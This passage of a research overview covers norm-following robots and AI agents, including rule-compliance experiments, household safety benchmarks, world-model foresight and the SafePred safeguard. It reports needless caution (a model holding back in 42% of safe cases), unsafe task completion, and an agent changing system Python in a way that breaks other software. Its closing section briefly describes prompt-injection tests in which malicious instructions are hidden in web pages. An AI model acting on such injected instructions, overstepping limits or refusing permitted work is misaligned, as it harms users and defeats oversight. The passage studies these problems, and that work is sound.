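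Errors also trigger duties that do not apply. The obeying agent received 129 orders to take the cube out of the centre, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not there. The pricing agent received 141 such orders, of which 57 were false. After a false order, the arm abandons its route to correct a violation that never happened, and the compliance rate does not reflect this detour. In a home, the consequences could be much more serious. If a care robot wrongly concludes that it has given someone the wrong pill, its repair duty might be to call an ambulance.

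The system logs each decision with the rule that applied and the facts behind it. Waldner and colleagues could tell perception errors from reasoning errors by comparing the log with the simulator's true state. A robot in a home could keep the same log, but someone would have to find out separately where the cube had been.

### One rule, four readings

The rule "the cube must stay out of cell 4" does not specify which part of the cube matters, or whether it may pass through. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under four readings of this one rule. The table shows the share of runs that complied:

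| What must stay out of the centre | Ignoring agent | Obeying agent | Pricing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cube's midpoint, when at rest | 35.2% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| The cube's midpoint, along its whole path | 13.8% | 94.8% | 55.7% |
| The whole cube, when at rest | 13.0% | 83.3% | 49.7% |
| The whole cube, along its whole path | 11.3% | 65.5% | 44.8% |

The obeying agent complied in almost all of its 400 runs under the most lenient reading and in fewer than two thirds under the strictest, a difference of 129 runs. The pricing agent complied more often under the most lenient reading than the obeying agent did under the strictest. By scoring the two under different readings, an engineer could therefore make an agent that trades violations for progress look more law-abiding than one that avoids them.

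Waldner and colleagues call this the ontological isomorphism gap, meaning that one legal conclusion has several faithful translations into limits on movement. Better cameras would not close the gap, because the right reading depends on what the rule is for. If the centre cell is a parking bay that must stay free, only where the cube comes to rest matters, but if it is wet paint, no part of the cube may ever touch it. They propose that each rule come with the measurement its drafters had in mind. They did not rerun the experiment with planners that enforce the other readings, so the table shows how the verdict changes, not how the arm would have behaved.

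### What three pushes can and cannot reveal

Unlike a rolling cart, the cube stops moving when the arm does, so the arm can always comply with the ban on entering the forbidden cell by not making the next push. With accurate predictions, looking one push ahead would be enough for that rule. Predicting the second and third pushes mainly helps the arm find a way round the centre.

The lookahead can also miss what happens during a push, because the world model predicts only an image of the cube at rest after each one. In 71 of the obeying agent's runs, every resting place was legal for the whole cube, but part of the cube crossed the centre while moving between two of them. Checking the path within each push could reveal such a crossing, but looking ten pushes ahead instead of three would not.

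A three-push plan misses consequences that come after the third push. Suppose the cube clips the centre on the first push and reaches the yellow cell on the fifth. The sign then turns red and the arm has to stop, but a plan made before the first push does not extend that far. The pricing agent therefore applies a 6.7 cm penalty to a violation that may prevent it from completing the task. A longer plan would not help by itself, because the agent scores only illegal positions and the final distance to the goal.

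None of the rules has a deadline either. If the cube had to reach the far corner within six pushes, an arm planning three pushes ahead could miss the moment when that became impossible, just as the care robot would miss it for the medicine if it looked only 20 minutes ahead.

A longer horizon would also make planning much slower, because the arm would have to simulate more of the future. It spent 12.5 seconds planning each push, whereas applying the rules took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision, so adding more laws would probably have little effect on the total time.

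### Rules that change while the robot is working

Planners usually test future states against current rules. In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues turned the sign from green back to white after the third step and added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre when the sign changed in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there legally until then. The arm could not have foreseen this change through physical prediction. The duty to leave the centre guided its next action, and by the following step it had moved the cube to a legal cell in 114 of the 152 runs. The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

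*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) deals with rules that people keep revising in conversation. Someone might say "do not share my medical records" and later "you may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking". The second statement makes an exception to the first because it is later and narrower. A broad ban that comes after a narrow permission cancels the permission. A ban that covers only part of what a permission allows makes an exception to it, whichever came first. Olson and colleagues prove that resolving conflicts this way never leaves the same act both permitted and forbidden.

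The system checks permission as a precondition of each plan. The researchers' chatbot, SocialBot, answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which they had constructed to cover every type of conflict. But it only had to judge whether it could share someone's preferences, and the method treats every obligation as a mere permission. If a user says "you must share my health conditions with my children", the agent may share them when asked but will never do so on its own initiative.

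Some rules of this kind also require prediction. In another of their examples, the user allows her records to be shared but adds "do not upset my husband". The agent can apply that ban only if it knows beforehand whether a disclosure would upset him.

### Protecting a deadline from a good opportunity

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested a direct way to protect a duty with a deadline. A simulated rescue vehicle has orders to save one particular victim within 45 time units, and it may come across others on the way. Entering a hazard zone breaks a rule. Their "dutiful" agent accepts a detour to another victim v only if:

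Allowed(s, v) ∧ CanStillSucceed(s, v) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)

The detour must not break any rule, must leave enough time to save the assigned victim, and must lead to a state s′ with a higher utility U than the present state s. The second condition is the test the care robot needed before vacuuming. The agent can check it without searching every plan, because it only has to work out whether it can still reach one person in time.

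Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran five agents through the same 1,000 random scenarios. These are the results when hazard zones did not slow the vehicle down:

| Agent | Avoids hazards | Makes detours | Checks the deadline before a detour | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | – | 100% |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Yes | No | – | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
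| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The deadline check raised the rate from 50.7% to 81.1%. The dutiful agent also saved more people in total with the check (1.54 per scenario) than without it (1.36). The three agents that avoid hazards never entered a zone.

The other 19% could have been saved, since the amoral agent saved everyone it was assigned. The hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, so most of these victims were probably inside one. The agents ranked the ban on hazards above rescue, and many people would want the opposite. When hazards did slow the vehicle, the amoral agent saved only 72.6% of its assigned victims, because its shorter route often took longer.

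### Learning duties by trial and error

A robot can also learn in advance which actions lead to violations later. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalize a learning agent for each violation instead of rewarding it for compliance. An agent rewarded for complying may prolong its task to collect more rewards.

For each duty, a small automaton tracks whether the duty has started, whether the agent has fulfilled it and whether the deadline has passed. The agent's state includes the automaton's state, so the agent can learn that an action now leads to a penalty much later. A contrary-to-duty obligation has its own automaton and penalty.

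The penalties have to be the right size, or the agent will break an important duty to obey a minor one. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, calculate them from a ranking of the duties. In their test, a merchant must reach the market by sunset and, less importantly, stay out of dangerous areas, but the only way to the market leads through one. When the merchant had only the duty to avoid dangerous areas, it circled near home until time ran out. When it had both duties, ranked correctly, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second, although the route through it offered more goods. Calculating the two penalties took about two and a half hours and used up to 256 GB of memory.

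Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, replaced the calculation with a search over possible penalties and trained neural networks to play Pac-Man. One duty was to eat a ghost before the score reached 100, and a less important one was to eat no ghosts. Without these duties, an agent missed the deadline in 73% of games and ate 3.6 ghosts per game. With them, it missed the deadline in 3.6% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the single ghost that the more important duty required. When the researchers added a duty to give up a turn after eating a ghost, the agent almost always gave up the turn.

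A second learning algorithm, given the same two conflicting duties, missed the deadline in 41% of games. Agents that had to learn from screen images never learned to handle the conflict. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the penalty for eating a ghost comes at once, while the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100, so the agent has trouble connecting the delayed penalty with its earlier actions. A robot that vacuums before delivering medicine faces the same difficulty.

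These agents also had a program that always correctly identified what had happened in the game. Neufeld and colleagues warn that a less reliable program would cause undeserved penalties and miss real violations. Such errors gave the robot arm false repair duties during a run, but during training they could permanently teach a robot the wrong behaviour. Training also involves breaking the rules many times. This is harmless in Pac-Man, but a household robot would have to be trained in simulation.

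### Setting a limit on the risk

Strict rankings also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a self-driving car whose highest duty is to avoid collisions will never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. They therefore let a large improvement in compliance with a minor duty outweigh a slight decline in compliance with a major one.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead write the acceptable risk into the duty. One of their examples is:

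P≥0.85 (¬hazard U goal)

The robot must have at least an 85% chance of reaching its goal without entering a hazard first. (U in the formula means "until".) The formula sets a single risk budget for the whole task, however many steps it takes.

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts with a policy that meets the duty and then revises it one state at a time. For each action available in a state, it calculates the chance of meeting the duty if the robot takes that action now and follows its current policy afterwards. It discards the actions whose chance is below the threshold and picks the one with the highest reward from the rest. They prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that meets the duty and can't be improved by any single permitted change.

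The algorithm can miss a better policy if reaching it requires changing two actions at once. In a test with six states, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 attempts, even when it sometimes tried permitted actions at random. A robot that misses the best policy earns less reward but still complies with its duty. However, this guarantee of compliance depends on knowing the exact probability of every outcome, and the robot arm's designers could measure its errors only after the arm had made them.

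## IS-Bench: testing whether household agents prevent and clear up hazards

Unlike the robot arm, which received its rules in writing, a household robot told to cook noodles has to work out for itself that the stove must be off when it finishes. In many such robots, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text) chooses each step and separate software carries it out. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models prevent the hazards that come up during ordinary chores and clear up the ones they create.

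The test has 161 scenarios in simulated homes, with 388 risks in total. At each step, the model receives the instruction, pictures of the scene from several angles, a list of objects it can handle and a record of its actions so far. It picks one of 18 skills, such as "open", "wipe" or "toggle on". The simulator then carries out the action and produces new pictures. The model can't test an action in the simulator before choosing it.

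Some risks, such as a bottle of oil on the stove, are visible from the start, but others appear only through the agent's own actions. If the task is to put an apple on a plate, the agent can't see that the plate is stained until it opens the cabinet. A test that requires the whole plan in advance can't show how a model would react to the stains.

### Precautions and post-cautions

Each risk in IS-Bench has a risky action r and a safety condition g. A precaution is a condition that must hold before the risky action, and a post-caution is one that the agent must meet after it. If aₖ is the k-th of n actions and sₖ is the state after it, the two rules are:

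precaution: if aₖ = r, then g holds in sₖ₋₁

post-caution: if aₖ = r, then g holds in sⱼ for some j from k to n

For the apple, r is putting it on the plate and g is that the plate has no stains. For the noodles, r is turning the stove on and g is that the stove is off. A post-caution is therefore an achievement obligation whose deadline is the end of the task. Unlike a restore constraint, it can also require something that was not true at the start, such as perishable food being in the refrigerator.

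Two faulty plans show why the test needs both kinds of rule:

| Plan | Check of the final state only | Check of each step by itself | IS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the apple on the stained plate, then wipe the plate | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Cook and serve the noodles, then stop with the stove on | Fails | Passes | Fails |

In the first plan, the apple ends up on a clean plate, but it has already touched the dirt. The second plan has the same fault as the earlier potato plan, which left a burner on.

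A one-step check can enforce a precaution once someone has written it down, because everything the precaution depends on is true or false before the action. A post-caution requires the agent to remember a duty over several steps. Even so, models in 2025 did worse on precautions than on post-cautions.

### The scores of 2025

Lu and colleagues count a task as a safe success if the agent achieves the goal and meets every safety condition it triggers. They also measure the share of triggered conditions that the agent meets, whether or not it finishes the task. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, four of the strongest models scored as follows:

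| Model | Task success | Safe success | Precautions met | Post-cautions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.4% | 32.3% | 18.3% | 81.8% |

Lu and colleagues report that models safely complete fewer than 40% of tasks, which is true of every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commercial models' success rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which fits a run of 80 tasks rather than 161, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably only three safely completed tasks.

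The gap between precautions and post-cautions is much larger. Lu and colleagues think that models can infer post-cautions from the written record of their actions, since "turned on the stove" suggests turning it off. To notice a stain, models have to look closely at the current picture. Timing probably matters too, because an agent can turn the stove off at any of several later steps but has only one chance to wipe the plate before the apple touches it.

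The share of conditions met can be misleading without the task success rate, because an agent that does almost nothing triggers few conditions. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-32B exactly which conditions to meet, it met all the precautions it triggered but completed fewer than 2% of its tasks.

### What listing the risks first gains and costs

In a second version of the test, each model's prompt included an instruction to identify the risks first and then plan steps to deal with them. The share of precautions taken rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points, and the task success rate fell by 9.4 points.

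Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from the prompt. Its safe success rose from 42.5% to 52.5%, while its task success fell slightly, from 78.8% to 75%. GPT-4o's safe success stayed at 33.8%, but its task success fell from 81.3% to 53.8%. The share of tasks it completed unsafely fell from 47.5% to 20%, so the prompt mostly replaced unsafe successes with failures. Failing a task is better than starting a kitchen fire, but if the task is to bring someone medicine, failing to complete it is also a breach of duty.

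### Is noticing the risk the bottleneck?

Lu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is noticing risks, because models did much better when the prompt stated the safety goals outright. These are the scores with the general reminder and with the goals stated:

| Model | Precautions met | Post-cautions met | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7% → 94.1% | 81.5% → 90.0% | 33.8% → 67.5% |
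| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% → 100% | 90.5% → 89.0% | 42.5% → 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.5% → 91.2% | 82.4% → 86.2% | 38.8% → 66.3% |

The evidence that models skip safety steps because they don't know the steps matter is strong for precautions but weak for post-cautions. The models could wipe a plate before using it, and usually did once they knew that it mattered. But Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about one in ten post-cautions whether or not the prompt stated them, so these misses must have another cause. Even with the safety goals stated, no model completed more than 67.5% of the tasks safely.

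A stated goal such as "The plate has no stains" also gives the model both the danger and the result it should achieve, so the experiment can't separate noticing a risk from choosing a remedy. A better test would mention only that the food might become contaminated.

Lu and colleagues also asked the models to name the risks before planning. Drawing boxes around the visible objects raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 47.8% to 65.7%, which suggests that the models miss some risks because of poor perception. But the models had to answer before they opened anything, so they could only guess whether there was a stain inside a closed cabinet.

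### Newer models on similar tests

*SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to IS-Bench, focuses on dangers that arise because one object is on, inside or close to another. For example, an agent might move a table before removing the vase on top. GPT-5.4 did best of the seven models, completing 73% of the tasks but only 40% safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 39% safely and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 27%.

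The scores show that newer models still often complete chores unsafely. Their similarity to the IS-Bench scores does not show that models have stopped improving, because the tasks differ. More safety guidance in the prompt helped only some models and sometimes reduced task success.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the spatial relations, because models usually did better on control tasks without them. For objects resting on others, GPT-5.4's safe success rate was 49%, against 93% in the controls. But for containers it was 34%, against 3% in the controls, which had other hazards that the model handled even worse.

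*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested the newest models on generated images of robots at work, including 540 sequences of two to eight frames. For each sequence, the model had to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, add safeguards, recover from a failure or call a human, then explain the risk and propose the next action. Claude Opus 5.5 got all of this right in 61.5% of sequences and GPT-6 Astra in 57.2%. A perfect score is not quite realistic, since the majority view of three additional experts matched the reference choice in only 91.7% of the sequences they checked.

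These results suggest that failing to notice hazards is not the main problem. Out of every 100 sequences that called for safeguards, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong type of response in about 30, misunderstood the risk in another 4 and proposed inadequate handling in another 18. It also rarely overlooked a danger altogether, proceeding in only 7% of the sequences where the robot should have refused, asked, added safeguards or called a human. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.4%. Both models were needlessly cautious much more often. Claude Opus 5.5 held back in 42% of the sequences where it was safe to proceed, and GPT-6 Astra in 26%.

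But EmbodiSafety always prompts the model about risk, and Farag and colleagues found that a model that recognises dangers when asked may not plan around them unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 might therefore correctly describe the danger of a stained plate in EmbodiSafety and still put an apple on it during a chore.

The sequences also show that judging the present situation depends partly on knowing what happened before. When Cui and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol only the latest image, its score fell from 57.4% to 43.1%. Shuffling the earlier images had almost the same effect. A robot that forgets what it has done would have similar trouble with post-cautions.

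### Recognising the last moment to intervene

A vision-language model can also watch a robot controlled by another system and raise an alarm when the robot is about to cause harm. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 438 simulated or generated videos of household accidents. Annotators marked when the movement towards danger became visible, when the accident became unavoidable and when it happened. An alarm counts as timely if it comes after the danger becomes visible and at least 0.2 seconds before the accident becomes unavoidable.

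| Model | Before any visible danger | Timely | Too late, but before the accident | No alarm before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 19.0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 8.7% |

InternVL3.5-8B had the highest share of timely alarms of any model tested. It also detected a hazard in 97% of the videos, but this figure means little. Every video contains a hazard, so a program that always raised the alarm immediately would score 100%.

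Pu and colleagues reduced premature alarms to 24.9% by having a small model monitor continuously and a larger one check doubtful cases. But the combined system took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, and they note that hazards typically unfold within one second. The delay would matter for a glass sliding off a tray, though not for a burner left on.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks cover a wider range of dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first one, built from real scenes and hospital injury reports. Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, separately tests whether a model can identify a danger and whether it can predict how an action would change that danger. In one example from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's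 pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury, then say whether telling the grandmother would eliminate the risk, reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged.

In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in 92.3% of such written cases on average. The best score for predicting an action's effect was about 74%. Models also did worse with videos than with text, by about 40 percentage points in GPT-5's case. When Jindal and colleagues asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. An error of half a second matters only if the answer is late, because the injury then happens.

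Google has since extended its tests to models that direct a robot's movements. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, announced a benchmark that tests whether such a model enforces safety constraints, monitors its surroundings, judges whether a task is physically possible and asks people when something is unclear. They report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Judging how far a task has progressed remains difficult, though a robot must do this to turn off the stove when the noodles are done. The model placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task only 57.4% of the time.

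### What annotated scenarios leave untested

IS-Bench checks conditions such as whether the stove is off, and does not simulate what happens after the agent stops, such as a kitchen fire. Such checks cover only dangers that someone has written a condition for. The benchmark's safety principles require the agent to keep flammable materials away from a burner before turning it on, and to store them elsewhere after wiping the burner. Neither principle applies if the agent turns the stove off and then lays a tea towel on the hot burner.

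GPT-4o drafted the safety principles from pictures of household scenes, and people then removed those that were very rare or hard to simulate. A danger that GPT-4o left out could therefore be missing from the test. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so this could inflate its score in particular.

A post-caution also has no deadline before the end of the task. For example, one requires the agent to close cabinets after taking something out, so that nobody bumps into an open door. An agent that closed all the doors only at the end would pass, although someone could have walked into one before then.

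In IS-Bench, however, only the agent changes the world. Nobody can walk into a door, no child comes into the kitchen while the stove is on, and nobody moves the oil bottle back. The simulator also can't check whether the agent follows some of the principles, such as drying a wet floor or keeping knives away from people. For these, Lu and colleagues test only whether the model mentions the danger beforehand.

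A safe plan can still cause harm when the robot carries it out. For example, a robot could choose the right moment to wipe the plate but knock a glass off the shelf while reaching for the cloth. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tested models that control a robot's movements directly. Among attempts that achieved their goal, the unsafe share ranged from 12.5% for OpenVLA-OFT to 37.5% for ACT.

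## Agents given a simulator: deciding when and how far to look ahead

In IS-Bench, models had to choose each action without trying it first. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine vision-language models simulate actions before choosing. In one of their examples, a household robot opens a window to let out smoke, and the wind blows loose papers into a spill, spreading it. A robot that had simulated opening the window could have moved the papers first.

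At each turn, the agent picks an action and decides whether to take it in the task environment or in a copy. If it uses the copy, the original doesn't change, and the agent sees pictures of the result before its next turn. The tasks were to cross a grid without falling into a hole (FrozenLake), find a target in a photorealistic scene, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes onto marked squares (Sokoban).

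The copy was exact, which rules out wrong predictions and so makes failures easier to interpret. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that we cannot always tell from an agent's failures alone whether a wrong prediction or a bad decision caused them.

### Optional and compulsory simulation

Qian and colleagues ran each model without a simulator, with an optional one, and with instructions to simulate every action before taking it:

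| Model | Episodes with any simulation, when optional | Success without a simulator | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
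| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better with an optional simulator, and only by one or two percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in almost every episode and scored eight points lower than it did without one. Even when instructed to simulate every action, GPT-5 ran no simulations in about one episode in ten.

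The models also answered questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. When the simulator was optional, GPT-5 never used it, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than about a percentage point. Requiring them to use it also made little difference to most models, but it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 52% to 48%.

In the interactive tasks, the results with compulsory simulation understate the value of foresight, because each episode ended after 15 turns and simulated turns counted. An agent that simulated before every real turn had only seven real turns. GPT-4o had averaged 11 turns on the navigation task without a simulator, and compulsory simulation lowered its success from 35% to 21%. On FrozenLake, where GPT-5 had needed fewer than five turns, compulsory simulation raised its success from 77% to 91%. But GPT-5-mini had needed fewer than two turns on FrozenLake,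 and its success still fell from 86% to 67%, so the turn limit doesn't fully explain the declines.

Simulating does not have to use up a robot's time in this way. The Bristol consequence engine, which always simulates, tested about 30 actions every half second.

### What to simulate, how to read it and when to act

Qian and colleagues trace the failures to three decisions that the agent has to make around each simulation.

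The agent has to decide what to simulate. Many agents tested only the action they already favoured. If an agent wrongly believes that a door is the way out, a simulated walk there may look like progress and strengthen that belief. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing them.

The agent then has to interpret the result. Interpretation was the main problem with the image questions, where vague requests produced ambiguous videos that misled the model further. Overall, Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused predictions about 15% of the time.

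Finally, the agent has to stop simulating and act. In the interactive tasks, agents often got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress. Episodes with more simulations also tended to end in failure. Simulation may have confused the agents, but harder tasks could also have prompted more simulation.

GPT-4o assigned most of these causes by comparing episodes with and without the simulator. Its label for the main cause matched the human reviewers' label in 49 of 60 cases, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact share for any one cause.

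The tests measured whether agents reached their goals, not whether they met duties. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out. An agent that does this gets the same score as one that runs out of turns while simulating. Only the first agent would breach a duty not to trap the box, but both would breach a duty to deliver it by a deadline.

### Later systems and newer models

Several later systems take some of these decisions away from the agent. In *ParallelWorld* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a planner proposes several actions, a simulator shows where each leads, and a separate verifier discards the less promising branches. The planner then decides whether to look further ahead. Compared with an agent that explored one action at a time, ParallelWorld did better on 26 of 28 kinds of spatial question. Its accuracy at detecting changes it had not witnessed rose from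 71% to 90%.

These gains came partly from what the simulator contained. For the spatial questions, ParallelWorld explored saved copies of the actual scene, so it could look behind an obstacle without moving. A robot in a home has no copy of places it has not yet seen.

Zhu and colleagues instead tested when an agent should accept a world model's suggestions. Two small language models chose which software tools to use, and a world model suggested changes to those choices and predicted the consequences. When Llama-3.1-8B accepted every suggestion, its average success fell from 63% to 51%. When it accepted only those whose predicted benefit exceeded an estimate of the possible error, success rose to 92%. Some of that gain comes from the suggestions, since a second model was helping to choose the actions.

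Selective use of a simulator may not be enough for household tasks. According to *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), an agent with selective foresight did best in simulated science experiments. But in a text-based household simulation, under one prompting method it tied with an agent that had no world model, and under another it did worse.

Newer models still misjudge how much an action will change. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited saved positions in a strategy game and asked models to predict the effects. A perfect prediction would score 1 and predicting no effect would score 0. Claude Opus 5 scored −0.08 and GPT-5.6 Sol −0.60. Both predicted the direction of change better than chance, but models tended to overestimate its size, even for edits that had almost no effect.

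Their advice still improved the plans of a weaker agent on average. In one game, Claude Opus 5 noticed that the agent had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one. It had the agent spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences, but the expected attack never came and the tax rise slowed the agent's research.

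### Longer horizons find more breaches and raise more false alarms

If each predicted step is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that a whole prediction is right is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

To get all 30 steps of a simulation right 95% of the time, the model would need to be right about 99.8% of the time at each step. Language models can fall far short of this. In *EnvSimBench*, GPT-5.4 without reasoning correctly predicted the message an agent would see after a state-changing action in 75.7% of cases, but it correctly predicted the new state in only 22.7%. At that rate, it would get two changes in a row right about 5% of the time. A plausible message is therefore weak evidence that the simulated state is correct.

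An error in a cube's predicted position affects a robot arm's compliance only if it puts the cube on the wrong side of a legal boundary. But the longer the prediction, the more chances there are for an error to make the robot predict a breach that would never happen.

Suppose a robot checks 1,000 plans. Twenty would lead to a breach, spread evenly over the next 100 steps, and each predicted step of a harmless plan has a 0.5% chance of showing a false breach:

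| Horizon | Real breaches within range | Harmless plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2 | 48 |
| 30 steps | 6 | 137 |
| 100 steps | 20 | 386 |

With the longest horizon, the robot could detect every breach, but it would reject almost 40% of the harmless plans. That might be acceptable for a robot choosing when to dust, but not for one that has to bring medicine. The table also makes the long horizon look better than it is, because an error early in the prediction could cause the robot to miss a real breach later on.

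Planning makes a robot more likely to choose an action whose breach its model has missed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that planners can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose all 20 plans that a robot considers would cause harm, and the model has an independent 5% chance of missing the harm in each. The chance that at least one plan looks safe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the robot would then choose a plan that looks safe but causes harm. Considering more plans would raise this chance.

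### Looking further only when it could change the decision

One remedy is to replan after every action, as ParallelWorld and the cube-pushing robot arm do, so that errors do not build up. But replanning cannot undo an action already taken, so it offers little protection if that action was pouring water on an oil fire.

The robot can also demand a larger predicted benefit when it looks further ahead. Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong the predicted value of an action can be. If the model predicts rewards correctly and each step is worth between 0 and 1 point, the limit with n steps left is:

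b = ½ n(n − 1)ε

Here ε is the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. With ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.9 points for 10 steps and 8.7 points for 30. Tripling the horizon makes the limit almost ten times as large because an error at one step can affect the reward at every later step. To be sure that one action is better than another, the robot has to allow for this error in its estimates for both actions.

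In small test worlds, a rule of this kind reduced harmful uses of the model's advice from 5.1% to 0.3%. But to work as a safety check, the rule needs a safe default. If the default is to start vacuuming, the robot would do so unless it were sure that waiting was better. The safe default is therefore to wait, because the robot would then need strong evidence before it vacuumed.

The best horizon also varies from step to step. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) says that shallow lookahead takes little computation but misses later consequences, while deep search takes a lot of computation. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to choose how many steps to simulate, including zero. For each step in an expert's demonstration, they find the depth that makes the expert's action most likely, after subtracting a penalty for each simulated step. With one small model,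 this approach completed 85% of simulated household tasks, compared with 83% for the best alternative in their main comparison. An agent trained this way would learn to check the 18:00 medicine delivery before vacuuming only if its demonstrations included similar decisions.

Looking further ahead does not help if the robot simulates the wrong futures. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car turning left across traffic. The crossing will most likely be clear, but a pedestrian may be hidden behind an obstacle. Simulating the clear crossing for another ten seconds would not reveal the pedestrian.

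One proposal is for the robot to simulate the most likely future and any credible alternative that could change its decision. A future counts as relevant if including it changes which action ranks best, which actions are acceptable or how much evidence the robot needs before acting. Limiting the alternatives to credible ones is important because a generative model can produce endless accident scenarios, and a car that tried to avoid all of them would never turn.

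The same test could guide how much to simulate. A robot needs little lookahead in a familiar place with plenty of room to stop, but more when its view is blocked or its escape route is shrinking. If an important uncertainty remains before an irreversible action, Ma and colleagues advise that the robot gather more information, wait or use a backup plan. They present this as a research direction, not a finished system.

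The robot also cannot simulate a danger missing from its world model, such as the falling towers that M1's model left out. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may contain everything a task requires but lack facts that matter for safety.

### SafePred: describing a long-term risk without simulating each step

A robot can sometimes predict that an action will cause trouble without predicting every step in between. The value functions in latent safety filters give this prediction as a number, while *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for agents that operate computers, gives it in words.

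One agent had to set up a programming project and tried to change the computer's main version of Python. This would have got the project running but broken other software that relied on the old version. Checking only the next screen would not have revealed this problem.

Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the current screen, the task, the agent's plan, its recent actions and written safety policies. The model predicts the next screen and then describes the action's longer-term effect, such as whether it advances the task or creates an obstacle that the agent cannot reverse. If either prediction violates a policy seriously enough, SafePred explains the problem to the agent, which has to revise its action and its plan.

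Chen and colleagues avoid long rollouts because errors would build up and something new, such as a malicious instruction on a web page, could appear at any step. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks that test safety, SafePred raised policy compliance from 87% to 99%. On WASP, which hides malicious instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 55% to 98%.

Most of these tasks involve immediate risks. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term, such as those where an agent might store a password in plain text. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

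| Safeguard | Tasks that complied with the policies | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 |
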